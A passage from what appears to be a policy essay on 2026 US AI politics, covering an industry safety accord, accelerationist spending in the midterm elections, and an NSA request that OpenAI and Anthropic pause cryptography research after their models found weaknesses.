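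The Accord benefits decentralists in one way, since it creates no licence and does not require audits of start-ups that did not sign. But its terms contain nothing about open weights, computing power for small developers or the right of ordinary people to use a model. If banks and government agencies begin to buy only from companies that meet its standards, small developers will also have to pay for audits whose terms their largest competitors helped to shape. Andreessen had accused Biden's officials of wanting a few big companies to work closely with the government, but under Trump, too, six big companies were at the table. Two of them, Nvidia and Meta, had commercial reasons to speak for open models, but no start-up was there.

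Compliance is also less voluntary than it would have been before June. No law penalises a company that misses the December deadline, but the government had already shown with Fable and GPT-5.6 that it could delay a model by other means.

### The midterms

Accelerationists had raised money for the November elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It campaigned for one national standard in place of state rules and copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, supporting friendly candidates of both parties and attacking those who wanted strict AI laws. Forlini notes that Brockman had also given $26 million to Trump's main political committee, MAGA Inc. The network was a remnant of the 2024 coalition, in which a venture firm that depends on open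 models and the president of a laboratory that sells closed ones could agree about state laws even if they disagreed on other issues.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups that favoured safety rules did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although a bill would still need Trump's signature.

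This does not show that voters rejected accelerationism. Transformer found little sign that AI decided many races, apart from some local contests and ballot measures. A wave for one party can also distort the record of a group that backs candidates from both. Suppose a committee backs 20 candidates in even races, 15 of them Republicans, and a wave gives every Democrat an 80% chance of winning. The committee can expect 4 of its 5 Democrats and 3 of its 15 Republicans to win, a total of 7 instead of 10, even if AI has no effect on the vote. If it had backed ten from each party, its expected total would still be 10. Primaries are a better test because the candidates belong to the same party.

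The losses still matter to politicians, who saw Fairshake's money frighten opponents in 2024. Candidates who win despite heavy spending against them have less reason to fear it in the next election.

### A request to stop research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The agency also wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate with it. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

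The two companies confirmed the discoveries on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), having told the government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They announced new restrictions on access to the findings but no pause.

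The request went further than the June controls, which had limited who could use finished models. A security agency reportedly asked American laboratories not to pursue a line of research. Supporters of American supremacy could defend this, because a weakness in a rival's communications loses its value once it is published. But a weakness that helps the agency spy on foreign networks also makes American networks harder to protect. Decentralists have more to lose than most people, because their cryptocurrencies, private messages and zero-knowledge proofs all rely on cryptography that outsiders can examine.

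In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese developers match this ability in five months, as Zhipu matched Mythos Preview's, they could find the same weaknesses by about May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.
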